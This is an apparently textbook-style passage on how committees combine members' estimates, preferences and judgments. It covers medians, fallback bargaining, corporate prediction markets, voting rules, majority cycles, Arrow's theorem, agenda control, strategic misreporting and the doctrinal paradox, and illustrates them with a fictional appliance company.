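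### When larger groups have better medians

Dietrich and List also prove a version of Condorcet's jury theorem for the median. It assumes that members' errors are independent given the truth and that members are equally competent. A competent member has a less than even chance of underestimating the true value, whatever it is, and a less than even chance of overestimating it. Under these assumptions, the probability that an odd-numbered group's median is exactly right never falls as the group grows, and it approaches 1.

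The median is too low or too high only if a majority of members err in that direction. Suppose each member forecasts to the nearest ten thousand units and has a 40% chance of being too low, a 40% chance of being too high and a 20% chance of being exactly right. The median is then exactly right 37% of the time with five members, 69% with 25 and 96% with 101. Both competence conditions can hold only if members have some chance of being exactly right, so the theorem suits rounded figures better than very precise ones.

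If members tend to err in the same direction, the median may converge on the wrong number. Suppose each member of a sales team has a 60% chance of forecasting too high, a 20% chance of being right and a 20% chance of forecasting too low. In a large team, the median will almost certainly be too high. The true value will lie between the 20th and 40th percentiles of the forecasts, so a quantile rule with *p* = 0.3 would select it. Dietrich and List cite work showing that a suitable quantile can correct for bias, but the company has to know roughly how biased its forecasters are.

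Dietrich and List's second theorem allows for shared evidence that sometimes misleads everyone, which limits how accurate the median can be, just as it limits a majority. Even accurate medians can be inconsistent when a committee estimates several linked quantities, because the median price times the median volume may not equal the median revenue.

### The median of what members want

The median has a different justification when the members' numbers are wishes. Suppose five members want advertising budgets of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 190 thousand euros. The three who want 120 or less will prefer 120 to any higher budget, and the three who want 120 or more will prefer it to any lower one. The median therefore beats every other budget in a two-way vote, which makes it the pairwise majority winner. The mean of 130 would lose to it by three votes to two.

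Black (1948) proved the median voter theorem for committees with an odd number of members. The theorem requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that the options can be arranged along a line so that each member has one favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Preferences don't have to be symmetrical, so someone who wants 120 may mind an overspend of 10 more than an underspend of 30.

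The median is not necessarily the best compromise just because a majority prefers it. The median budget of 120 minimises the total distance between the result and what members want (110, compared with 120 at the mean budget of 130). The mean minimises the total of the squared distances (5,000, compared with 5,500 at the median). If members' dissatisfaction grows in proportion to what they concede, the median leaves the least dissatisfaction overall. If large concessions cause disproportionately more dissatisfaction, there is a case for the mean. Black later argued in *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees* (1991) that a committee should choose the option that members rank highest "on average", and that more than one procedure is acceptable because there is more than one kind of average.

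Single-peaked preferences are plausible for many budgets, but not when a member wants all or nothing. Suppose an engineering head thinks a half-funded research project would be useless, so she ranks a large budget first, a zero budget second and a medium budget last. Finance ranks zero first, then medium, then large, while marketing ranks medium first, then large, then zero. The result is a majority cycle, in which zero beats medium, medium beats large and large beats zero.

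The theorem also does not extend to proposals that differ in more than one respect, such as launch date and budget. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) provides a partial substitute. Under certain conditions, no alternative can defeat the average voter's favourite if a change requires a 64% majority. A committee of five would need four votes, but the wishes of five people may form any pattern, so the result is a better guide to large electorates.

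Averaging has a practical advantage when a committee divides a fixed budget. If three members propose to split €100,000 among three projects as 50–50–0, 50–0–50 and 0–50–50 (in thousands), the average shares add up to 100, while the medians add up to 150. Lorenz and Neumann (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics and Collective Decisions*, report that weighted averaging is the only procedure that treats the projects alike and gives nothing to a project that every member would leave unfunded, but that organisations rarely use it. They also suggest that discussion can help even if members still disagree, as long as they come to see the options as points along the same line, in which case the median voter theorem applies.

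### Compromise over options that are not numbers

A committee choosing between options such as a phone app and a quieter fan can't take their mean or median. Brams and Kilgour (2001), in *Fallback bargaining*, describe a procedure that needs only each member's ranking of the options. Members start by accepting only their first choice, then also accept their second, then their third, until enough of them accept the same option. The committee decides beforehand how many are enough.

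Suppose the product committee can add one feature to the air purifier.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Phone app | Better filter | Quieter fan | Smaller case |
| Sales | Phone app | Better filter | Smaller case | Quieter fan |
| Marketing | Phone app | Better filter | Quieter fan | Smaller case |
| Engineering | Quieter fan | Better filter | Smaller case | Phone app |
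| Operations | Smaller case | Better filter | Quieter fan | Phone app |

The committee chooses the phone app in the first round if three members' support is enough, and the better filter in the second round if it needs four or five. The unanimous version makes the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible, since every member ranks the filter first or second, while two rank the app last. But the committee then passes over the app, which is a majority's first choice and would win every two-way vote.

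Brams and Kilgour describe the unanimous result as at least middling in everybody's ranking. That is true for two people, because their lists must overlap once each accepts more than half the options, but it isn't guaranteed for a larger committee. If four members each rank a different one of four options last, every option is somebody's last choice. Members can guard against this by marking a point in their rankings below which they would rather have no agreement, but the committee may then end up with the status quo.

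The procedure also gives members a reason to misreport their rankings. Suppose two department heads must share an office in the north, the centre, the south or on a remote industrial estate. One ranks them in that order. The other ranks them south, centre, north, estate. If both are honest, they agree on the centre in the second round. If the first head falsely ranks the estate second and the south last, they reach the third round, where the north and the centre tie, which gives the first head a chance of getting the north. But if the second head also falsely ranks the estate second, they agree on the estate, which both like least. Brams and Kilgour think this risk may deter people from misreporting, especially if they don't know each other's rankings.

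A ranking doesn't show how much a member dislikes an option. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, measure how much this missing information can worsen the choice. They treat members and options as points in a space and judge a choice by its total distance from the members. If the committee stops once at least half the members accept an option, that total is at most five times the smallest possible, compared with a previous bound of 11 times. No rule that uses only rankings and no lottery can guarantee better than three times the smallest total. If members instead approve a fixed number of top choices, whatever the others prefer, the total can be any number of times larger than the smallest possible. These are worst cases, and an ordinary committee will usually do much better.

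### When splitting the difference is worse

People who disagree about a number often settle on the midpoint. This is fairly safe for estimates, because the midpoint between two forecasts is always at least as close to the truth as the worse forecast, but a plan halfway between two others can be worse than both.

Suppose an air purifier costs €60 to make. The marketing head wants to sell it in supermarkets for €100, and the engineering head wants to sell it to clinics for €260.

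| Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 50,000 | €2.00 million |
| €180 | 12,000 | €1.44 million |
| €260 | 10,000 | €2.00 million |

At €180, the company loses most of the supermarket customers and gains few clinics. Either head's plan would earn €560,000 more than the compromise. A midpoint is worse than both plans only if profit dips between them. If profit rises to a single peak and then falls as the price increases, the midpoint is at least as good as the worse plan. A committee should therefore ask whether an intermediate option would work before it averages two proposals.

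Choosing one side's plan leaves the other side with nothing, although the company can make up for this by giving the losing side its way on another product. Choosing one plan also changes how people bargain, because an extreme proposal is likely to lose if the chair picks whichever plan looks more reasonable. When the chair always splits the difference, each side gains by making an extreme proposal, as with the mean.

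People don't always insist on equal shares. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, found that pairs of participants avoided an equal split when another outcome would have paid one of them more without paying the other less. Many pairs even gave up an equal split for an unequal one that paid one of them less but had a larger total. The participants were bargaining over their own earnings, so committee members spending a company's money may behave differently.

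### Prediction markets inside companies

Some companies combine employees' forecasts through a prediction market, in which participants trade contracts that pay out according to what happens. If a contract pays 1 when a project finishes on time and nothing otherwise, a price of 0.7 suggests a 70% chance. The price is a kind of compromise among the participants' forecasts, in which people who bet more have more influence.

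Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, compared forecasts from markets at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries with forecasts made by company experts at about the same time. The last column below, calculated from their figures, converts the squared errors back into ordinary units.

| Company and forecast | Comparison | Cut in mean squared error | Cut in typical error |
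|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly car sales | Six models over 13 weeks | 26% | 14% |
| Google, demand for products | 52 markets | 27% | 15% |
| Koch, economic figures by range | 185 markets | 8% | 4% |
| Koch, economic figures above or below a threshold | 296 markets | 9% | 5% |

The Ford comparison is the most informative, because the company relied on its expert's forecasts to plan production and few of the traders could see them. But with only 78 forecasts, the market's improvement over the expert was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.104). The expert's forecasts also contained information that the market's did not. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the best combination of the two gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38, so Ford would probably have done better to use both.

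The Google and Koch results are statistically stronger, but the comparison was easier for the markets. The experts there were choosing ranges or thresholds for the contracts and may have taken less care than a professional forecaster would. The traders could also see those ranges, so they could add their own opinions to the expert's. None of the comparisons shows whether a market beats a simple mean or median of the same employees' forecasts, which would be cheaper to collect.

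Employees were often too optimistic. Prices in Google's markets overstated the chance that projects would finish on time by an estimated 24 percentage points. Members of a project's team and their friends tended to bet on good news. More experienced traders bet against the markets' biases, which had largely disappeared by the end of the study. Ford's markets on new car features did worse. Prices implied that features with mixed support among employees had a fair chance of appealing to focus groups, but none of those features reached the required level of interest. The Ford data cover only the first 15 days, so traders had little time to learn.

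Traders' errors can be correlated, just like those of committee members. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades. A market with hundreds of traders may therefore contain far fewer independent opinions than traders.

Other companies have had some success. Chen and Plott (2002), in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, found that a market at Hewlett-Packard forecast sales better than the company's usual methods. *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (2017) reports that, in a long-running trial at the chip maker Intel, a system based on pooled betting often forecast more accurately than the company did, especially over short periods. An earlier version, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*, gives the system's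 success rate against the official forecast as 59%, but that figure doesn't show how much accuracy Intel gained.

Whether a company keeps a prediction market may depend more on its managers than on the market's accuracy. At Google, traders correctly doubted that the company would fill a senior post that had been open for six quarters. An executive joked to staff that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", the company changed its plans for the job, and it met the goal that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers had markets shut down or limited after they forecast trouble with projects. The managers may have already known about the problems and not wanted to discourage staff, or they may have preferred that nobody could measure a project's prospects before it failed. Companies may also have a legal reason to limit markets, because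 a price that reveals the likely failure of a major project may count as inside information. Google avoided running markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

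## Choosing among three or more options

A committee can settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote and a number by taking the median. No rule is as obvious for choosing among three or more separate options, and sensible rules can produce different winners from the same set of rankings. Suppose the appliance company's nine-member board must decide whether to launch the air purifier nationally (A), try it in one region first (B) or not launch it (C).

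| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A (national launch) | B (regional trial) | C (no launch) |
| 3 | C (no launch) | B (regional trial) | A (national launch) |
| 2 | B (regional trial) | C (no launch) | A (national launch) |

| Rule | How it works | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The option with the most first places wins | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
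| Two-round runoff | The top two in the plurality count go to a second vote | C 5, A 4 | C |
| Borda count | A first place earns two points and a second place one | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |
| Pairwise majority | An option wins if it beats every other in a two-way vote | B beats A 5–4 and C 6–3 | B |

Plurality counts only first choices, so it ignores the fact that five members rank a national launch last. A national launch would lose a two-way vote against either of the other options. A runoff never chooses such an option, because the winner has to beat the other finalist. But a runoff can eliminate a good compromise early. Here it eliminates the regional trial, even though six of the nine members prefer the trial to no launch. The trial wins every two-way vote because the options run along a line from a full launch to none, and the members' preferences are single-peaked.

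### Majority cycles

When preferences aren't single-peaked, majorities can form a cycle, as in the earlier disagreement over a research budget. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, give the standard example. Member 1 ranks the options A, B, C; member 2 ranks them B, C, A; and member 3 ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Plurality and the Borda count both produce a tie, because each option gets one first-place vote and three Borda points. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, treats such cycles as one case of a wider problem, in which majority votes on linked yes-or-no questions contradict one another.

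Many committees would vote on two of the options and then put the winner against the third. If members vote honestly, the order of the votes decides the result.

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A or C | C |
| B or C | B | B or A | A |
| A or C | C | C or B | B |

The option held back for the final vote always wins. A chair who knows the three rankings can therefore get any result by choosing the order. This wouldn't work on the nine-member board, because the regional trial beats each of the other options in a head-to-head vote.

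### An extra option that changes the winner

The Borda count never produces a cycle, but how it ranks two options can depend on a third. Suppose three of five members prefer supplier A to supplier B, and the other two prefer B. With one point for a first place, A wins by three points to two. Supplier C then makes an offer that all five members consider worse than B's. The first three members now rank the suppliers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins with seven points, against six for A and two for C.

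Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but C now sits between B and A in two members' rankings, and the Borda count treats the wider gap as stronger support for B. They may think A is much worse than B, but a ranking can't show whether they do. B's supporters could exploit this by inviting a bid from a supplier much like B but slightly worse.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that no rule can avoid all such problems. His theorem covers rules that combine two or more members' rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, which may include ties. No such rule meets all four of the following conditions.

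| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Every profile leads to a consistent collective ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C | Pairwise majority |
| Unanimity | If every member prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B | A fixed ranking that ignores the members |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how members rank A against B | Borda count |
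| Non-dictatorship | No member's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want | The chair's ranking is final |

*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) notes that pairwise majority fails only the first condition. In a 2019 talk on group decisions, Prasad illustrates the third condition, the least familiar, with housemates who choose chocolate ice cream over vanilla, learn that the shop also has strawberry, and switch to vanilla.

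The proof shows that any rule that meets the first three conditions has a dictator. A group of members is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the other members think. Unanimity makes the whole committee decisive.

The next step is to show that a group is decisive on every pair of options if it can prevail on one pair when everyone else disagrees. Suppose a group can get A ranked above B when everyone else prefers B. Now let its members rank the options A, B, C, while the others put B above both A and C. The collective ranking still puts A above B, by independence, and B above C, by unanimity, so to be consistent it must put A above C. This holds however the others rank A against C, so the group is decisive on that pair. Similar arguments extend this to every pair.

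A decisive group of two or more people always contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose the group is split into two parts and the committee has the rankings from the majority cycle: A, B, C for the first part, B, C, A for the second and C, A, B for everyone outside the group. Both parts prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, the first part has prevailed alone, because nobody else prefers A to C. If it doesn't, B must be above A, and only the second part prefers B to A. Either way, one part is decisive by itself. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

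### What an organisation can do about it

Arrow's theorem shows that every non-dictatorial rule breaks one of the other conditions for at least one profile. A committee might never meet that profile, so the theorem doesn't rule out sensible choices. Lorenz and Neumann describe a related "democratic trilemma", in which a rule can have at most two of three properties: it accepts all preferences, it never chooses an option when a majority prefers another, and its collective rankings are consistent. An organisation can decide which of these it needs least.

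A board can restrict itself to two options and choose between them by majority vote, although whoever picks the two then has much of the power.

Another is to ask for more than rankings. Suppose the three members in the majority cycle score each option from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Member 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 19 |

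C wins because member 2 likes it almost as much as they like B, which the rankings could not show. Adding another option would leave these totals unchanged as long as members didn't adjust their scores. But the totals are meaningful only if a 9 from one member means about the same as a 9 from another. Scoring also encourages members to exaggerate. Member 1, who likes C least, could make B win by giving B a 10 instead of a 5.

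Prasad recommends approval voting, in which members vote for every option they would accept. In his example, two of three friends prefer pepperoni pizza to cheese but would eat either, and the third would eat only cheese. A majority vote chooses pepperoni, while approval voting chooses cheese, which all three accept. He argues that approval voting avoids cycles and satisfies independence, but it satisfies independence only if members' approvals don't depend on what else is available. A member who approves a mediocre supplier when the only alternative is terrible may withdraw that approval when a good supplier makes an offer. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* reconstructs voters' likely preferences in seven real approval elections and finds strong evidence that approval voting would have chosen the pairwise majority winner whenever there was one.

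A committee can also keep using two-way majority votes and accept that they will sometimes produce a cycle. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often cycles occur.

### How often cycles occur

If three members rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% (12 of the 216 possible profiles). Cycles are more likely when there are more options and less likely when members share a way of looking at the question.

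Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in 253 national elections in 59 countries. They took surveys in which voters had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale and converted the ratings into rankings. They found only one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups.

National electorates differ from committees in size and in the kinds of options they consider. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) provides a comparison that includes much smaller groups.

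| Votes | Number | Share with a pairwise majority winner |
|---|---|---|
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| American ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The online polls most closely resemble committee votes. The 74% with a pairwise majority winner had an average of 33 ballots and nine options. The other 26% had no such winner, though not necessarily because of cycles. Ties are common in small groups and can also prevent an option from beating all the others. Even so, a committee with a long list of options should expect occasionally to find no pairwise majority winner.

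### Control of the agenda

A chair can influence a decision through the agenda even when there is no cycle. Plott and Levine (1978) studied this in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* after their flying club had to choose a fleet of aircraft. Early meetings had narrowed the options from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. The club was to choose by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, in some circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

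With hundreds of options, a club can't vote on every pair, so an agenda has to divide them into groups. The division can change the result, as the nine-member board shows. Suppose the chair first asks whether to hold a regional trial and, if the answer is no, lets the board choose between a national launch and no launch. If members vote for the trial only when it is their first choice, it loses by seven votes to two. The board then rejects a national launch by five to four. The result is no launch, although six of the nine members would have preferred a trial.

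The same question could have the opposite result if members vote to avoid their worst outcome. Every member's last choice is either a national launch or no launch, so they would all approve the trial. A chair who wants to manipulate the agenda therefore has to know how members will vote on a question that combines several options. Plott and Levine acknowledged that they had not identified the exact principles behind agenda influence or how far it extends.

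The chair's power can be greater when members are dividing money. Lorenz and Neumann cite a "chaos" theorem that a series of majority votes can steer a decision to any point when options vary in more than one dimension. Suppose three department heads plan to split €99,000 equally and each cares only about their own share. One head, who chairs the committee, proposes €39,000 for herself, €60,000 for the second head and nothing for the third. The first two gain, so the proposal passes. She then proposes €97,000 for herself, nothing for the second head and €2,000 for the third. She and the third head gain, so this passes too. The second head would have done better to reject the first proposal, but he could have known that only by foreseeing the next one. The chair also needs the power to stop the voting there, because the other two could easily agree on a split that gives them both more.

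A casting vote can help a chair less than it seems to, because it can give the other members a reason to unite against her. *Where Power Resides in Committees* (Granic and Wagner, 2018) analyses a three-member committee that uses plurality voting, with the chair's vote deciding any tie. The chair prefers A to B to C, the second member C to A to B, and the third B to C to A. If all three vote for their first choice, they tie and the chair gets A. But the other two can see that the chair will vote for A, which the third member likes least. If the second member votes for C, the third does best to vote for C too, and the chair's last choice wins.

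In an experiment with 96 students, who were paid more when the committee chose an option they ranked higher, the chair did much better than predicted. A won 56% of the votes and C won 40%, and only 37% followed the predicted pattern exactly. The chair did better mainly because one ordinary member sided with the chair. This happened more often when the chair had earned the role through a word-coding task than when the role was assigned at random, but even randomly assigned chairs got their first choice 52% of the time. The students could not talk to each other. In a real meeting, the two ordinary members could agree to vote together, but the chair could also bargain with one of them.

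### Misreporting a ranking

Members can also manipulate the result by submitting false rankings. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that this is almost unavoidable. It applies to any rule that accepts all possible rankings, always chooses one winner, and allows at least three options to win. Unless the rule makes one member a dictator, there is some profile in which a member can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

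For example, suppose the three members in the majority cycle submit rankings, and the rule compares A with B and then compares the winner with C. If all three rank honestly, C wins, which is member 1's last choice. If she submits B, A, C instead of A, B, C, then B beats A and C in turn, each by two votes to one, and she gets her second choice. If all three members look ahead in this way, the order of votes still decides the result, but a chair who wants C to win should save A for the final vote, whereas with honest members she should save C.

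Members can manipulate the Borda count by ranking a strong rival to their favourite below where they really place it. In the supplier example, two of A's three supporters could rank C ahead of B even though they prefer B. A would then win with six points, against five for B and four for C.

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, and choosing the median avoids the problem when preferences are single-peaked. It also doesn't show that manipulation is common or easy. Member 1 needs to know how the others will vote, and a member who guesses wrong may end up with a worse result.

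Some committees need a full ranking instead of one winner. A hiring committee, for example, may rank several applicants in case its first choice turns the job down. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that asking for a ranking doesn't solve the problem of strategic voting. The paper uses the Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in a different order. The ranking A, B, C has a distance of one from B, A, C and two from C, A, B. The paper assumes that members want the collective ranking to be as close as possible to their own.

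Lederer proves that when an even number of members rank five or more options, any rule that treats members equally and respects unanimous preferences sometimes rewards misreporting. With four options, the proof requires the number of members to be a multiple of four. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a five-member committee. Lederer also proves that rules that adopt the majority's ranking whenever it is consistent sometimes reward misreporting if there are at least four options and enough members.

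The main proof relies on a computer search. Lederer translated the conditions into a logical formula and showed that no rule could meet them with two members and five options, or with four members and four options. He then extended these cases to larger committees. The shortest proof he found of this kind uses about 200 profiles. A separate proof-checking program confirmed the theorem.

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance from the members' own rankings. With three options and a suitable way of breaking ties, members have no reason to misreport under this rule. Lederer also compares how much members can gain from misreporting when there are more options. He counts the pairs of options that the committee's ranking puts in a member's preferred order when that member misreports, and divides this by the count when the member is honest. With ten options, the ratio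 can reach at least 35 under Kemeny's rule and has no upper limit under the Borda count, but it never exceeds 8 under a rule that ranks options by the worst place any member gives them. These are worst cases, and typical gains may be much smaller.

### Scoring methods in engineering

Engineers often compare designs on several criteria, and companies choose between projects in much the same way. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem stretching to other fields* (Gaertner, 2018) describes a long dispute in engineering design over whether Arrow's theorem undermines these methods. According to *Impossible by design* (McComb and colleagues, 2017), George Hazelrigg and Maarten Franssen hold that the theorem applies to every problem with several criteria or several decision-makers. On this view, the criteria act like voters. Three made-up fan designs show how this can cause trouble.

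| Design | Cost | Noise | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €40 | 60 decibels | 9.5 years |
| B | €42 | 50 decibels | 5 years |
| C | €44 | 51 decibels | 10 years |

A is better than B on two of the three criteria, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two. Counting criteria therefore produces the same majority cycle as counting members' votes.

In Pugh's method, a common way of choosing between designs, the winner can depend on which design is used as the reference. Engineers pick one design as the reference and mark each of the others as better or worse than it on each criterion. For some sets of rankings, C wins when A is the reference, A wins when B is, and B wins when C is. *Pugh Controlled Convergence and Social Choice Theory* reports that, in about a third of cases for a typical application, the chosen design either depends on the arbitrary reference or is wrong.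 That figure comes from counting all possible patterns of rankings, which may not resemble those in real projects. The paper also describes how the method usefully encourages engineers to revise designs and invent new ones, which a count of rankings can't measure.

Scott and Antonsson reply in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* that the theorem applies only indirectly, because engineers explicitly compare degrees of preference. Suppose the company decides that one decibel less noise is worth €1 and an extra year of life is worth €2. C costs €4 more than A, but its lower noise is worth €9 and its longer life €1, so C is better by €6 overall. By the same method, C is better than B by €7. The cycle appeared only because counting how many criteria favoured each option ignored the size of the differences.

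This reply works if the company can agree on how much a decibel of fan noise matters. *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) distinguishes between combining people's preferences and combining a design's performances on different criteria. A team may have to do both. If its members disagree about the value of a quieter fan and submit only their rankings of the designs, they face Arrow's problem however good their measurements are.

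Scoring can also go wrong with measured data. Many scoring methods give the best option on each criterion 100 points and the worst 0. Suppose cost has a weight of 60% and noise 40%. A fan that costs €40 and makes 60 decibels then beats one that costs €50 and makes 52 decibels, by 60 points to 40. If the company adds a fan that costs €100 and makes 50 decibels, the new fan comes last with 40 points, but the second fan now beats the first by 82 to 60. The new fan widens the range of costs, so the €10 difference between the first two is worth only 10 points instead of 60. The company can prevent this by fixing the scale before it knows the options.

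Some researchers doubt that such reversals matter much. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) show in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs* that the charts engineers use to compare designs two at a time give the same results as the Borda count, so they also violate independence. They call the theoretical consequences devastating but doubt that the practical ones are. *Impossible by design* examines this by using real preferences to simulate how often different rules would be fair. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust methods that only count wins or ranks, but a weak objection to scores with fixed scales and agreed trade-offs.

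### Completing a cycle

A committee that uses two-way votes needs a way to choose when those votes produce a cycle. A 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, one of the few real cycles that Todd and Volić found, shows how Kemeny's rule makes that choice. Voters preferred Mike Hutchinson to Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick to Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo to Hutchinson by 46. Any ranking of the three must overrule at least one of these majorities, and each majority it overrules adds its margin to the total number of disagreements with voters.

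| Ranking | Majority it overrules | Added disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo | Manigo over Hutchinson | 46 |
| Resnick, Manigo, Hutchinson | Hutchinson over Resnick | 299 |
| Manigo, Hutchinson, Resnick | Resnick over Manigo | 557 |

The other three rankings each overrule two majorities and produce more disagreements than the first ranking. Kemeny's rule therefore chooses the first ranking, and Hutchinson wins. Hutchinson also wins under minimax, which chooses the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and under ranked pairs, which accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Plurality would have chosen Resnick, who had the most first places.

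Resolving a cycle in this way violates independence. If Resnick had withdrawn, Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson by 46 votes, even though voters' views of those two would not have changed. Every rule that follows the majority when there are only two options has this problem, because whichever option wins a three-way cycle would lose to one of the others if the third dropped out.

Kemeny's rule can also be slow to compute. There are six ways to rank three options, about 3.6 million ways to rank ten and more than two quintillion ways to rank 20. A computer can easily handle the short lists most committees consider, but members can't check the result themselves as they can with a show of hands. Simpler counts can go wrong too. Oakland used a runoff system, and an error in the counting procedure led officials to first declare Resnick the winner.

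Kemeny's rule can still end in a tie. In the three-member cycle, the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each have a total distance of four from the members' own rankings. The committee then has to draw lots, let the chair decide or keep the status quo. It should agree on which of these to use before the vote, because afterwards each member will know which tie-break favours their own first choice.

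## Decisions that depend on several linked questions

Suppose three managers at the appliance company agree to launch a fan heater only if it is safe and customers want it. They answer as follows.

| Manager | Is it safe? | Do customers want it? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineering | Yes | No | No |
| Marketing | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

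Each manager's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. Two of the three managers think the heater is safe and two think customers want it, so by their own rule they should launch it. Yet two of the three reject the launch. This can happen because a different pair of managers makes up each majority, so no manager has to hold all three majority views.

### From contract cases to a general problem

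Kornhauser and Sager identified this problem in appeal courts. In their best-known example, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breach of contract, which he does only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The judges split the same way as the three managers, so the defendant wins if they vote on the outcome but loses if they vote on each issue and then apply the law.

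This conflict between two ways of counting the same opinions is called the doctrinal paradox. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, traces it to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 paper and mentions a similar example from 1921. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, dates it to their work of 1992 and 1993. He adds that the contract example simplifies American law, and that the real cases Kornhauser and Sager examined are too intricate to show the paradox as clearly.

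The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2001 that any group can face this problem, with or without a legal doctrine. He called the general form, in which majorities accept statements that cannot all be true, the "discursive dilemma". Mongin thinks the difference between this dilemma and the doctrinal paradox matters, because only the paradox requires someone to first sort the questions into premises and a conclusion.

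In an example from List, a government votes on three statements: it can afford a budget deficit; if it can afford one, it should spend more on health care; and it should spend more on health care. A third of the ministers accept all three, a third accept only the first, and a third accept only the second. Majorities therefore accept the first two statements but reject spending more on health care, which follows from them. Unlike the three managers, who agreed on how their questions were linked, these ministers disagree about the link itself.

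Majority voting can produce a contradiction only if there are at least three statements that can't all be true together, although any two of them can. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two contradictory statements can both win a majority only if some member accepts both. Three majorities may have no member in common, so three statements that conflict as a set can each win a majority even if every member is consistent. A majority cycle is the same problem with statements such as "A is better than B".

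### List and Pettit's theorem

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem applies when a committee must answer two separate questions and a third that depends on both, such as whether the heater is both safe and wanted. In such cases, no rule meets all four of the following conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A procedure that breaks it |
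|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members may submit any complete and consistent set of answers | The committee votes only when members' views are similar |
| Collective rationality | The committee answers every question, and its answers are consistent | Majority vote on each question |
| Anonymity | Members count equally | One manager's answers always stand |
| Systematicity | The committee's answer to each question depends only on members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question | Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion |

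*Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2016) gives a short proof that the three managers can illustrate. Two of them accept that the heater is safe, two accept that customers want it, and two accept that the company should not launch it. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the committee must accept all three statements or none of them. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the committee accepts none, it must accept their opposites and launch a heater it considers unsafe and unwanted. The proof can be extended to any larger odd number of members by adding pairs in which one member accepts both premises and the other accepts neither.

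The result resembles Arrow's theorem, and in later versions that drop the anonymity requirement, only dictatorships satisfy the remaining conditions. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) find dictatorship even when members judge only what may or must be true.

### Linked estimates

Dietrich and List show that committees have the same problem with numerical estimates. In their example, three experts estimate a country's productivity (output per worker), employment and gross domestic product (GDP, its total output). GDP must equal productivity times employment.

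| | Productivity (€ thousand per worker) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

Each expert's estimates of productivity, employment and GDP are consistent with one another, but the group's medians are not. Median productivity times median employment gives a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, because average productivity (103) times average employment (30) gives €3,090 billion, which differs from the average GDP estimate.

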